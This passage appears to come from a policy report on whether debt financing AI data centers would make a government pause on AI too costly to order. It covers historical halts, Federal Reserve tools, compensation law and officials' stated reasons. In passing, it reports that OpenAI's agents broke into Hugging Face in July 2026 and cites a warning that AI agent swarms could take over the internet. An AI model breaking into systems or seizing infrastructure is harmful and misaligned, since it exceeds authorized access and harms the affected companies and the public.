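The authorities did not rescue the bondholders. Utilities had discussed spreading the debt across all the region's electricity customers, but too many parties had to agree, and Congress would have had to change the law. The lasting official response was to improve disclosure. In June 1989, the US securities regulator adopted a rule to get investors better information about municipal bonds, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board Gallery on Municipal Securities Regulation*.

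The exact legal defect is unlikely to recur with AI. The court applied a rule that protects taxpayers and utility customers from unauthorized promises by public bodies, whereas Meta and Oracle are private companies with broad powers to sign leases. But a tenant paying for an idle data center could have the same strong motive as the utilities to look for a way out, perhaps in a change-in-law clause. A promise to pay "for any reason whatsoever" is therefore of limited comfort to lenders, since no court has tested one in a pause.

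### The ban on deepwater drilling

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At the end of May, the US government banned the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, but existing wells kept producing oil. The ban was more like a ban on building data centers or a cap on training than a halt on running AI models.

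The offshore oil drilling ban affected 33 rigs, according to InvestorPlace's *Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium Struck Down*. A federal judge struck it down in June, and the Interior Department issued a revised version in July. The government lifted the ban in October, more than a month early.

The government first estimated that the 2010 offshore drilling moratorium would eliminate 23,000 jobs. In July, *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), a study for the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, predicted losses of about 8,200 jobs and $2.1 billion of output on the Gulf Coast, and about 12,000 jobs and $2.8 billion nationally. The government later cut its own estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 jobs, most of them lost only temporarily. The head of an offshore industry group objected that the new estimate played down the harm, according to MarineLink's *NOIA President Drilling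 Moratorium Job Losses*.

By August, the worst job-loss forecasts had not come true because companies were waiting to see how long the drilling ban would last, according to a New York Times report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Job Losses Over Drilling Ban Fail to Materialize*. In January 2011, GNO, Inc., a regional business group, also found that the large job losses people feared had not occurred, according to HuffPost's *Jobs Lost to Deep Drilling Ban Less Than Predicted* (2011).

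Job counts don't capture all the damage, because employers lose money when they keep idle workers on the payroll. The spill cleanup also created work on the same coast, and some drilling would have stopped for safety reasons even without a ban. Still, GNO had no obvious reason to understate the harm to local businesses, and its finding suggests that companies will absorb considerable losses if they expect a halt to be short.

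Oil companies usually rent drilling rigs by the day, and the rigs' owners use that income to pay their costs and debts, much as a data center developer uses rent. Some of these rigs rent for as much as $600,000 a day, according to InvestorPlace, so an oil company could pay more than $100 million for a rig that sits idle for six months.

Anadarko Petroleum argued that the ban was force majeure and let it end its rig contracts. It invoked the force majeure clause for three of its four rigs in the Gulf (Rigzone, *Tapering Utilization in Gulf of Mexico Likely*). Noble Corporation, which owned one of the three, the Amos Runner, disputed the claim. Anadarko asked a federal court to cancel the Amos Runner contract (Vanderford 2010, *Anadarko Says Drill Freeze Should End Rig Contract*). The companies eventually settled their $100 million dispute (Law360, *Anadarko, Noble Settle $100M Post-Spill Rig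 Contract Fight*), so the case did not establish whether a temporary government ban lets a customer end its contract.

Other companies found cheaper ways to share the loss. Another oil company, Cobalt, used its force majeure clause at a cost of $15 million. For a different Noble rig, the Clyde Boudreaux, the owner and its customer agreed to a standby period, according to NS Energy's *Noble signs agreement on Clyde Boudreaux* (2010). They planned to negotiate a new contract afterward at $397,500 a day. It would run for the time left on the old contract, and the standby period would not count against that time. The owner would get much of its income later instead of losing it, which would help a lender that was willing to wait.

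In a later case, Tullow Oil canceled a rig contract in December 2016 after Ghana barred new drilling in a field in waters that Ivory Coast also claimed. A London judge ruled in 2018 that Tullow had been wrong to claim force majeure and ordered it to pay the rig's owner, Seadrill, about $254 million, according to Hart Energy. AI companies that tried to abandon leases during a pause would run a similar risk, depending on how the leases were worded.

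### How the three cases compare with AI

| | Chinese property | WPPSS plants 4 and 5 | Gulf drilling | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the economy | Very large | Debt of about 0.06% of US GDP | Forecast output loss of about 0.02% of US GDP | Debt of a little over 3% of US GDP |
| Final payer | Home buyers | 88 utilities, whose contracts failed | Oil companies, which still had income from existing wells | Hyperscalers, laboratories and other customers |
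| Speed of the halt | Nearly three years to comply | WPPSS stopped work itself, then canceled eight months later | Almost immediate | Immediate or gradual, depending on the order |
| Value of the assets | Fell, especially for unfinished homes | Mostly lost | Mostly kept | Buildings may keep their value, but chips age quickly |

AI debt is much larger than the WPPSS default was, but a pause would be unlikely to hurt households as directly as China's property slump did. About 70 percent of Chinese household wealth is in real estate, according to Business Day's *IMF urges China to make 'brave choices'* (2025). American households do not invest their savings directly in unfinished data centers, though many own shares in the companies building them.

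The comparison could change as the industry borrows more. If debt financed 60 percent of the $10.3 trillion buildout that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, companies would borrow about $6 trillion by 2032, roughly a sixth of a year's GDP. A sudden halt would then be harder to contain, and a rescue on the scale the IMF recommends for China could cost the United States well over $1.5 trillion.

The contrast between the WPPSS plants suggests that the final payer's strength matters more than whether anyone finishes or uses the asset. Meta and Google, with their advertising income, resemble Bonneville, but they are weaker guarantors in one respect. Bonneville could raise electricity prices because its customers had few alternatives, while advertisers can take their money elsewhere. AI labs and neoclouds are more like the 88 utilities.

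**Speed of the halt.** A gradual halt is not necessarily safer. Chinese developers had almost three years to adjust, and Evergrande still failed halfway through. The drilling ban came with almost no warning but did less harm than expected. Oil companies expected to drill again within months and did not need constant new loans to survive. An AI company with long-term funding might cope better with a sudden six-month pause than a heavily indebted one would with a cap that tightened over three years. A sudden order would still be worse for investors who had borrowed against AI shares.

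Halted industries differ in how well their assets keep their value. The owner of an idle drilling rig can move it to another country's waters or wait, since it will drill about as well in six months as it does today. A quarter-built nuclear plant has almost no other use. Data centers are somewhere in between. Ordinary cloud customers could use the buildings during a pause, but the chips would keep aging. Owners could try to move the chips abroad, unless the pause came with an export ban.

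## What authorities could do to pause AI without a credit crisis

A government that orders a pause can choose its date, length and exemptions, an advantage it lacks in an ordinary financial crisis. It can also prepare rescue programs beforehand. The argument's fourth premise, that authorities could not contain the defaults at acceptable cost, is therefore less plausible for a planned pause than for an emergency order after an AI accident.

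### What the Federal Reserve may lend

The Fed lends to banks against collateral through its discount window. A bank with unsold construction loans for Oracle's data centers could probably borrow against them as long as the borrowers were still paying. Funds, insurers and neoclouds cannot use the discount window. To lend to them, the Fed would have to use its emergency power under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which applies only in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

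In 2008 the Fed used that power to lend $85 billion to a single insurer, AIG. Congress then added limits in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010:

- A program must be open to a broad group of borrowers, which the Fed's rules define as at least five. It cannot exist to save one company.
- Borrowers must be solvent. The rules exclude companies in bankruptcy and those that have generally failed to pay their debts on time over the previous 90 days.
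- The collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
- The Treasury secretary must approve the program.

The Fed could not rescue only CoreWeave, but it could open a program for all owners of AI data centers. A neocloud that had paid its lenders on time until the pause began might qualify in the first weeks, but it would not qualify after missing several months of payments.

### The corporate bond programs of 2020

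When the pandemic closed much of the economy in March 2020, investors sold corporate bonds and companies had trouble borrowing. On March 23 the Fed announced two programs to buy corporate debt, one for new bonds and one for existing bonds. It soon set their combined limit at $750 billion.

The Fed's purchases came to about $14 billion, less than 2 percent of the limit, and it bought nothing through the program for new bonds. Most of the programs' effect came from the promise to buy. On the day of the announcement, investment-grade companies were paying about 4 percentage points more than the US government to borrow. By the time the Fed made its first purchases in May, the gap was a little over 2 points. Interest rate cuts and a very large spending law also helped narrow the gap.

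A similar promise could work well for hyperscalers during a pause. Most of them would still have plenty of income, and investors would mainly need reassurance that they could sell the bonds. Under the 2020 rules, a company needed an investment-grade rating on the day before the announcement, but could still qualify if it later fell slightly below that grade. Oracle, which has the lowest investment-grade rating, would narrowly qualify under those rules, but CoreWeave would not.

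Central banks can also respond to forced sales by buying bonds. In September 2022, British pension funds had to sell government bonds quickly to meet demands for cash, and each sale pushed prices lower. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds, bought £19.3 billion in 13 days, and later sold them at a profit. If hedge funds that had lost money on AI shares began dumping government bonds, the Fed could do much the same without lending to any AI company.

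### Borrowers whose income has stopped

Emergency loans help a borrower that is short of cash but will be able to repay later. They do not replace lost income.

Suppose a neocloud's chips have four useful years left and bring in $900 million a year after running costs. Its debt payments are $700 million a year over the same period. A halt on running advanced models stops its income for the first year, and the Fed lends it $700 million at 6 percent to make that year's payments. Repaying the Fed over the remaining three years would take about $262 million a year. The neocloud would then owe about $962 million a year, more than the $900 million it brings in, so the loan would only have delayed its default.

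A building owner with the same income and payments, but 20 years left, could repay the Fed's loan over 19 years at about $63 million a year. It would owe $763 million a year in total, which it could easily pay. Emergency lending therefore suits data center buildings much better than chips.

Under the collateral rule, the Treasury would also need to provide several times as much protection per dollar as in 2020 if losses matched the harsh case described earlier. In 2020 it planned to absorb the first $75 billion of losses on the corporate bond programs, or 10 cents for each dollar the Fed might lend. In the harsh case, most borrowers outside the hyperscalers defaulted and lenders lost $245 billion on $545 billion of debt, or 45 cents on the dollar. The Treasury has an emergency fund, from which it pledged up to $25 billion in 2023 to protect the Fed's loans to banks, but a much larger sum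 would probably require a vote in Congress.

During the pandemic, when governments had ordered many businesses to close, Congress provided about $800 billion of loans to small businesses and forgave most of them. The Fed's Main Street program, which served midsize companies, lent only about $17.5 billion of a possible $600 billion. Its loans had to be repaid, so they were less useful to businesses without customers than grants were.

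Voters might be less willing to help AI companies than restaurants. In *金融稳定应成为美联储AI议程核心*, Judge (2026), a finance researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expects the Fed to face great pressure in a panic to guarantee data center debt and the private lenders that hold it. He thinks AI is now less popular than Wall Street was in 2007, and that rescuing both could destroy what is left of the Fed's independence.

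### Designing a pause that borrowers can survive

A government could avoid some of these costs by writing the order so that fewer payments stopped, but each concession would leave some of the danger from AI in place.

**Advance notice** of a pause mainly helps companies refinance. With six months' warning, a developer could extend a loan about to fall due, and a laboratory could raise cash before investors lost interest. But lenders may withdraw long before the deadline, as they did from China's property developers. Notice also gives laboratories time to rush through one more large training run, which might produce the model the government feared. It would be safer to stop large training runs at once and give notice only of measures that threaten current income, such as switching off existing models.

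**Exempting existing models** from a pause would let laboratories keep earning the customer revenue they use to pay for computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have lost 45 percent of its revenue and still covered its bill for computing and infrastructure, though not its other costs. A government could therefore restrict some uses of existing models without immediately making Anthropic depend on its reserves to pay that bill. This exemption probably does more than any other to prevent defaults. However, it offers no protection if the danger comes from a model already on sale, and people could keep finding new ways to misuse the exempted models.

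**Letting builders finish half-built sites** would protect construction draws and the rent that starts when a building opens. It would also stop tenants from canceling over a missed deadline. The safety risk is that laboratories could use the added computing capacity to break a training cap, or to train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. A government could reduce this risk by allowing the buildings but not the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, builders could then complete the $2.6 billion of building and power equipment on a typical 200-megawatt campus, but would have to wait to install the other $5.6 billion. Lenders to the building would be fairly safe if the lease counted an empty data center as finished, but chip suppliers and the lenders who finance chips would not be protected.

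**A fixed end date** for the pause helps borrowers refinance and helps owners hold on to chips instead of selling them cheaply. But researchers may not have solved the safety problem by then. If they haven't, the government would have to let training resume anyway or extend the pause, and an extension would make lenders less likely to believe the next date.

The government could instead limit how long borrowers bear the cost of a pause. For example, a pause could last until regulators were satisfied, with the government promising to cover rent on idle buildings after the first year. Meta's rent at Hyperion is roughly $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt, so covering 10 gigawatts of similar buildings would cost about $15 billion a year, excluding chips and electricity. That subsidy is large, but small compared with the possible credit losses. Tenants like Meta, which can afford the rent, would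 not need it.

A pause law could also extend every construction deadline in private contracts by the length of the pause, so that a one-year ban did not trigger a tenant's right to leave after a 180-day delay. It could temporarily bar lenders from seizing sites whose owners kept paying interest. Minnesota passed a similar law during the Great Depression, giving struggling homeowners more time before they lost their homes. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), partly because the relief was temporary and the owners had to keep paying a reasonable rent. Such a law costs taxpayers little, but it makes lenders wait, and lenders with debts of their own may be unable to do so.

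### When the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, so it would have to compensate owners if it seized their chips. It might not have to if it only ordered them to stop using the chips, because courts often let regulation reduce the value of property without compensation.

In 1942 the US government ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent wartime work. The owners sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had not taken over the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation, though it said courts should be especially skeptical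 of freezes longer than a year.

These rulings suggest that companies would usually lose claims over a short construction ban or training cap. The outcome of claims over a long halt on running models would be harder to predict. Courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and a two-year halt would use up much of a chip's useful life.

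Foreign investors may also be able to take a government to an international tribunal, since many treaties allow this if it expropriates their investment or treats them unfairly. The United States is fairly well protected from such claims, because no treaty gives Japanese lenders such as MUFG this right against it, and Canadian investors such as CDPQ, one of CoreWeave's lenders, have largely lost theirs. Tribunals also tend to accept genuine safety rules that treat everyone alike. In 2005, one rejected a claim of nearly $1 billion by the Canadian company Methanex over California's ban on a gasoline additive.

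Germany's experience is less comforting. In late 2010 it allowed its nuclear plants to operate for longer. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, it withdrew that extension, closed eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the phase-out was mostly lawful, but that the operators deserved compensation for money they had spent relying on the 2010 extension and for some electricity that an earlier law had entitled them to produce.

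In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The Swedish company Vattenfall got €1.4 billion of that and dropped a treaty claim of about €4.7 billion.

Recent official encouragement can therefore make a halt more expensive. A US executive order encourages federal agencies to support data centers with loans, guarantees and tax incentives, according to *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report (Ramzanali 2026). General encouragement gives owners a weaker claim than the specific legal rights in the German case, but a guarantee for a particular site would strengthen its owner's claim. A government that wants to be able to order a pause should say so in any such agreement.

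Compensation also comes too late to prevent defaults. The German companies waited ten years for theirs, but a neocloud would need the money within months. A government that expected to owe compensation would therefore do better to pay part of it at once.

### Taxpayers already stand behind life insurers

Some public support would start without a new law. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds protect its policyholders up to a limit, commonly $250,000 for an annuity. The funds raise most of the money afterward by charging surviving insurers. In 44 states, those insurers can recover the full charge through tax credits over time, according to Dayen, a journalist at *The American Prospect*. If the funds needed $10 billion in those states, insurers would pay first, and state taxpayers would eventually bear most of the cost.

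Granato and Drall argue in *Private Credit's State Backstop* that this arrangement lets private equity firms take risks at the public's expense, because the firms do not have to pay if their insurers fail. In 2024, insurers owned by private equity firms put 49.5 percent of their new investment into privately placed assets, compared with about 14 percent at other insurers. They estimate that defaults on more than 15 percent of private credit loans could make insurers insolvent.

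A pause might not push the default rate on insurers' private credit to the 15 percent threshold. If data center loans made up 10 percent of an insurer's private credit and all of them defaulted, the default rate would be 10 percent. If they made up 30 percent, the rate would reach the threshold when half of them defaulted. Nobody outside the insurers knows which example is closer to the truth.

Others think the danger is exaggerated. KBRA argues that holding private credit does not by itself put an insurer at risk of insolvency, and calls the guaranty funds a last resort. KBRA earns money from rating private debt, but it is right that the funds would pay policyholders only after an insurer's own capital had run out. ICLE, a law and economics research center, found that insurers with more private credit generally looked financially stronger. It attributes this mostly to differences among the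 insurers, so the result does not show that the loans made them safer. The data also come from years without a large AI default.

The guaranty funds would have the most trouble if several insurers failed at once. Granato told Dayen that it is unclear whether the funds could manage the failure of a major insurer, because each state would have to handle its own part. Granato and Drall want the funds to collect money in advance, as federal deposit insurance does, and to charge the insurers' parent companies too. Making private equity firms pay in before a pause would shift some of the cost from taxpayers to them.

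### Buying stranded data centers

Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies or their lenders, and says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares. If neoclouds and SPVs go bankrupt, he wants governments to consider buying their data centers cheaply, perhaps at court-ordered auctions, and turning them into a public cloud.

The public cloud could build on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing. Federally funded laboratories and state computing centers could own and run the sites. Ramzanali wrote about a crash caused by overinvestment, but the plan might suit a pause even better. A government that owned the chips could use them for weather forecasting or medical research and keep them out of forbidden training runs. It would be harder to check what a private buyer did with the chips, especially if the buyer were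 abroad.

The plan would do little to prevent a credit crisis, though. Governments would buy only after the owners had failed, and Ramzanali warns them not to bid up the price. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus cost $41 billion and carried $30 billion of debt. If a public agency bought it for $12 billion, the lenders would lose $18 billion. They would lose nothing if the agency paid $30 billion, but that would be a bailout. A modest public bid could still help by setting a minimum price when there were no other buyers.

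A government could get money to borrowers before they default by renting their computing capacity. Ramzanali mentions a proposal under which companies would lease spare computing to government systems. The government would not have to own chips that would soon be out of date. It would need to have the contracts and researchers ready before a pause, because finding enough public uses for several gigawatts would take too long once the pause had begun.

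### What regulators have done to prepare

All these plans depend on knowing who owes what to whom, which American regulators may not fully know. Fed officials have said that existing data may miss banks' indirect exposure to AI through data centers and private credit funds, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026).

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs, is responsible for spotting such dangers. In a November 2025 letter, Rep. Foster's office (2025) asked it to form a working group on the risks of AI investment and to report within 90 days on any contingency plans it recommended. The council announced an AI working group in December, but gave it the broader purpose of looking for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient as well as monitoring the risks. In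 its annual report, the council also recommended using the group to find "regulatory impediments" that keep financial companies from adopting AI, according to FedScoop.

On January 22, 2026, Elizabeth Warren and three other senators asked the working group to open a formal investigation of AI debt (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They urged the council to work with the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that can compel financial companies to hand over data. The senators wanted confirmation by February 13.

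Since then, the group's public work has mostly concerned banks' use of AI. The council and the Treasury held four discussions with financial and technology companies, the last on May 19, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). U.S. Treasury (2026) reported that participants in an April discussion talked about sharing data and testing AI tools. On July 15, the council heard about the group's work and discussed what AI might mean for capital markets, but U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that meeting does not mention an investigation of AI debt. In September, the council discussed household finances, fraud and bank regulation, and heard that the financial system remained resilient, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

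Some Treasury staff were more worried. NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers* revealed a draft that compared the AI market to the dotcom bubble. According to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Disruption*, the staff had prepared it for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other regulators, but a Treasury spokesperson dismissed it as unvetted. In October, Bessent played down the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*).

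In June, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), which would give the Office of Financial Research 180 days to order financial companies to report their AI investments. For each loan, the companies would have to report the borrower, size, interest rate, length and collateral, along with the borrower's off-balance-sheet debts. The office could exempt banks with less than $10 billion of assets and companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure. The council would have to publish its findings within a year.

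Those data would show where losses might fall, but not whether a pause would cause them. Regulators would also need to know when customer contracts end, who can leave them after a government order, and which guarantees would still apply. The bill lets the office ask for any other information it considers necessary, so the office could collect these terms. The senators' letter implies that the office could start without a new law.

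### Limits, stress tests and clearer contracts

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants to keep retirement savings away from the riskiest debt. Its *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* suggests making pension funds sell securities that depend on data centers, holding their managers to stricter duties, or requiring them to disclose more. The institute's co-director, Sarah Myers West, told senators in June that Congress should step up oversight before a crisis and commit to stopping what she considers a bailout already under way. She also criticized a proposal to open workers' retirement accounts to private credit in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*.

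Disclosure is the safest of these ideas. Forcing funds to sell AI debt could cause the price falls that the sales were meant to protect savers from. It could also move the debt from pension funds, which can hold it for years, to hedge funds that may have to sell within days. A limit on new purchases would avoid sudden sales and stop any one fund or insurer from depending too heavily on AI. Developers would pay more to borrow, and might build less.

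Regulators could also test how banks and insurers would withstand a government-ordered halt. A useful test would assume that AI laboratories lost 90 percent of their revenue overnight, that nobody would refinance an AI loan for six months, and that used chips sold for a fifth of their original price. Each lender would report which contracts it expected customers to keep paying and who had promised to cover the rest. Regulators should run the test once with a known end date and once without, to see how much knowing the date helped lenders.

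Investors might take a public test as a sign that a pause was coming. A private exercise would avoid that, and the Treasury already runs such exercises. In July it told the council about one in which several agencies rehearsed their response to a geopolitical shock.

Contracts could settle many of the remaining disputes in advance. A lease might require the tenant to pay full rent for the first year of a government-ordered pause and half after that, while the lender postponed repayment of the principal. It could also extend construction deadlines by one day for each day of the pause and specify that any guarantee would still apply. Lenders would charge more if the clause left them with more of the risk, but they would know how much they could lose. Regulators could encourage such clauses by asking banks to hold more capital against loans without them.

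Existing leases would be hard to change, because one side would usually have to give something up. But if the buildout goes as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, companies have yet to sign most of the loans and leases that would be in force in 2031.

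## Whether the debt makes AI too big to pause

AI is "too big to pause" if fear of the financial damage stops a government from ordering a pause it would otherwise order. The argument's fifth premise is that governments are already in this position or soon will be. This premise is about how officials make decisions, so the most useful evidence is how they have responded to proposals for a pause and what reasons they gave.

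### What the phrase means

The claim that debt makes AI too big to pause means that officials think a particular pause would be worth ordering if finance were not a concern, but cancel, delay or weaken it because they expect it to cause defaults that spread. One test is to imagine that companies had paid cash for the same data centers. If officials would still refuse to pause, debt is not the reason.

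The table compares the claim with three ideas that people could easily confuse with it.

| Idea | What happens | Would it happen if companies had no debt? |
|---|---|---|
| Too big to pause | A government leaves AI companies alone because it fears a credit crisis | No |
| Too big to fail | A government rescues a firm because its failure would hurt many others | Rarely |
| Lobbying | Companies persuade officials not to pause | Yes |
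| Economic cost | Officials decide that a pause would cost too much in growth, jobs or share prices | Yes |

These can overlap. For example, a lobbyist might warn of a credit crisis, and officials might believe the warning even if the financial system could cope with a pause.

The phrase "too big to pause" does not seem to be in wide use, but some people have made a similar claim. *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause*, a blog post by marcom promoting the technology firm PalTech, argues that $7.6 trillion of AI infrastructure commitments over five years makes a global pause nearly impossible, because every new data center gives more people a financial interest in continuing. This argument is mostly about economic cost and political pressure. It also treats planned spending as if it were already at risk, although companies would keep much of that money if a pause stopped them from building.

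### Why a government might back down

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce in advance may not be the best one to carry out when the time comes. One of their examples is a government that does not want people to build on a flood plain. It might announce that it will never pay for flood defenses, but people know it will want to protect the houses once enough are standing, so they build and the government pays for the defenses.

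A government could have the same problem with AI. Suppose it warns in 2027 that it will order a pause if models become too dangerous. If lenders doubt the warning, they will keep financing data centers. By the time the danger appears, much more debt may depend on AI, so a pause would cost more than it would have in 2027.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole applied this idea to groups of firms in a 2012 paper on collective moral hazard. In their model, banks take on too much short-term debt because they expect the authorities to cut interest rates if many banks get into trouble together. The authorities would not cut rates for one reckless bank, so a bank gains from being reckless only when others are too.

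The same could happen with a pause. Suppose ten AI companies can each borrow cautiously, adding $10 billion to lenders' losses in a pause, or heavily, adding $30 billion. The government will pause only if total losses would be below $200 billion. If one company borrows heavily and nine are cautious, losses would be $120 billion, so the government would pause and the heavy borrower would be in trouble. If all ten borrow heavily, losses would be $300 billion and the government would not pause. A company that stayed cautious while the other nine borrowed heavily would also be protected from a pause, but it would probably grow more slowly.

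AI companies began borrowing heavily because construction costs outgrew their cash. There is no sign that they did it to deter a pause, but their debt could still discourage a later government from ordering one.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments cannot credibly promise not to rescue an industry critical to the economy or national security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) likewise says that a government cannot convincingly disown its implicit promise to bail out critical sectors. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful, which Trout calls "charity hazard". Trout works for a company that insures AI and would benefit if policymakers acted on this concern. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the evidence that protected companies take more risks as mixed.

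Investors seem to expect help mainly for the strongest borrowers. In August 2026, Bank of America's credit strategists wrote that the Federal Reserve's pandemic bond programs had permanently lowered the extra return that investors demand on investment-grade bonds, because the Fed could revive them. Dow Jones' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* put that extra return at about 0.8 percentage points, near a historic low. Investors were demanding about 15 percent on CoreWeave's bonds that autumn, which suggests they were not confident of a rescue.

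### How a regulator might weigh the risks

Suppose a regulator expects a long halt on running advanced models to cause $250 billion of credit losses, about the same as in the earlier harsh case. The regulator also sees a 20 percent chance of a wider financial crisis that would cost another $3 trillion, or about 9 percent of a year's GDP. That risk adds $600 billion, bringing the total expected cost to $850 billion.

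If a pause would cost $850 billion and an AI catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the pause is worth its financial cost when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.7 percentage points, because $850 billion is 1.7 percent of $50 trillion. All these figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption changed | Expected financial cost | Smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe that justifies a pause |
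|---|---|---|
| None | $850 billion | 1.7 points |
| Credit losses double to $500 billion | $1.1 trillion | 2.2 points |
| No chance of a wider crisis | $250 billion | 0.5 points |
| Chance of a wider crisis rises to 50% | $1.75 trillion | 3.5 points |
| Catastrophe would cost $10 trillion | $850 billion | 8.5 points |
| Catastrophe would cost $500 trillion | $850 billion | 0.17 points |

Doubling the credit losses makes little difference to whether a pause is justified. The chance of financial contagion matters more, and the size of the possible AI catastrophe matters most because reasonable estimates of it vary widely. A regulator who thinks AI might kill billions of people would have little reason to consider the debt.

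For smaller dangers, the debt could determine whether a pause is worthwhile. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or more, according to Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. If the damage were $500 billion, a pause that cost $850 billion would not be worth it, even if it were certain to prevent the damage. A regulator with these numbers would look for a narrower measure than a pause.

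The answer also depends on whether a pause would make AI safer. Koopman and Frazier say it would not, because developers find and fix problems by releasing models and watching how people use them. They note that three years passed after the 2023 open letter without the catastrophe its signatories feared, though they were writing before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anyone who shares their view would oppose a pause even if the data centers carried no debt.

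The example also leaves out the benefits people would lose while AI progress stopped. If those were worth $1 trillion, the total cost would be $1.85 trillion, and the financial damage would account for less than half of that.

Officials may give the financial risk more weight than it gets in this arithmetic. Everyone would know if their order set off a credit crisis, but nobody could prove that it had prevented a catastrophe. Fear of blame might therefore lead them to reject a pause whose benefits outweighed its harms. But they could also expect blame if they ignored warnings and a disaster followed, which would make them more willing to order a pause.

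### The reasons officials have given

American officials have rejected several pauses in 2026 without giving debt as a main reason. Maine's governor vetoed her state's construction ban over a single $550 million project, which matters a great deal to a small town but does not threaten the credit system. Koopman and Frazier's reply to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does not mention debt.

President Trump has mostly talked about China. In September, after Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". On September 29 he promised never to "stifle" AI and announced a voluntary accord under which companies would have internal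 and external reviews (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

Officials might keep quiet about fears of a credit crisis, since admitting them could alarm investors. But Trump had other strong reasons to oppose a pause, and would probably have opposed one even if the companies had no debt.

The best evidence that financial worries can influence AI policy is the stock market's fall after the November midterm elections. On November 5, two days after Democrats won control of Congress, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the fall to fears that a Democratic Congress would restrict AI. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*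 (Gioino, 2026) put the loss at $3 trillion and emphasized fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centers. EconoTimes cautioned that the election may not have been the only cause, because investors also worried that AI shares were overpriced.

Trump responded the next day by posting that he supported AI "100%". *트럼프 "초지능은 황금. 100% 지지"…민주發 AI 규제론 견제* (이, 2026) described the post as an attempt to counter growing calls for regulation. He also promised to work with states to support AI investment, according to RYT9's *ทรัมป์ประกาศหนุน AI เต็มที่ หลังตลาดหุ้นผวาเดโมแครตออกกฎสกัดการพัฒนา AI*. Shares partly recovered that day, but *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash* (Barrett, 2026) linked the recovery to a strong jobs report.

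A president who reacts within a day to a fall in share prices might well hesitate to order a pause that would cause a larger fall. But Trump already opposed limits on AI, so the sell-off did not change his policy. People were also alarmed mainly by share prices rather than the risk of default. By the cash test, the episode is evidence that the economic cost of a pause deters officials, but only weak evidence that debt does.

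Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) forecasts that a two-year pause would cut the S&P 500 by 27.8 percent, and expects such a fall to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken the pause. The forecast ranges from 18.9 to 35.9 percent, depending on how important AI is to economic growth and how much of AI's value requires new training runs. Even the low figure is more than four times the fall on November 5. But the author also expects voters worried about their jobs to push for a strong pause, and does not predict which side will win.

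Some of the largest borrowers might not object to a slowdown. On September 14, the first trading day after Amodei called for one, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explained that investors were distinguishing companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (Reuters, 2026) also reported that some investors thought guardrails could help the sector. A government considering a training cap would therefore hear warnings from chipmakers and neoclouds, but perhaps fewer from the hyperscalers, which owe about half of the debt.

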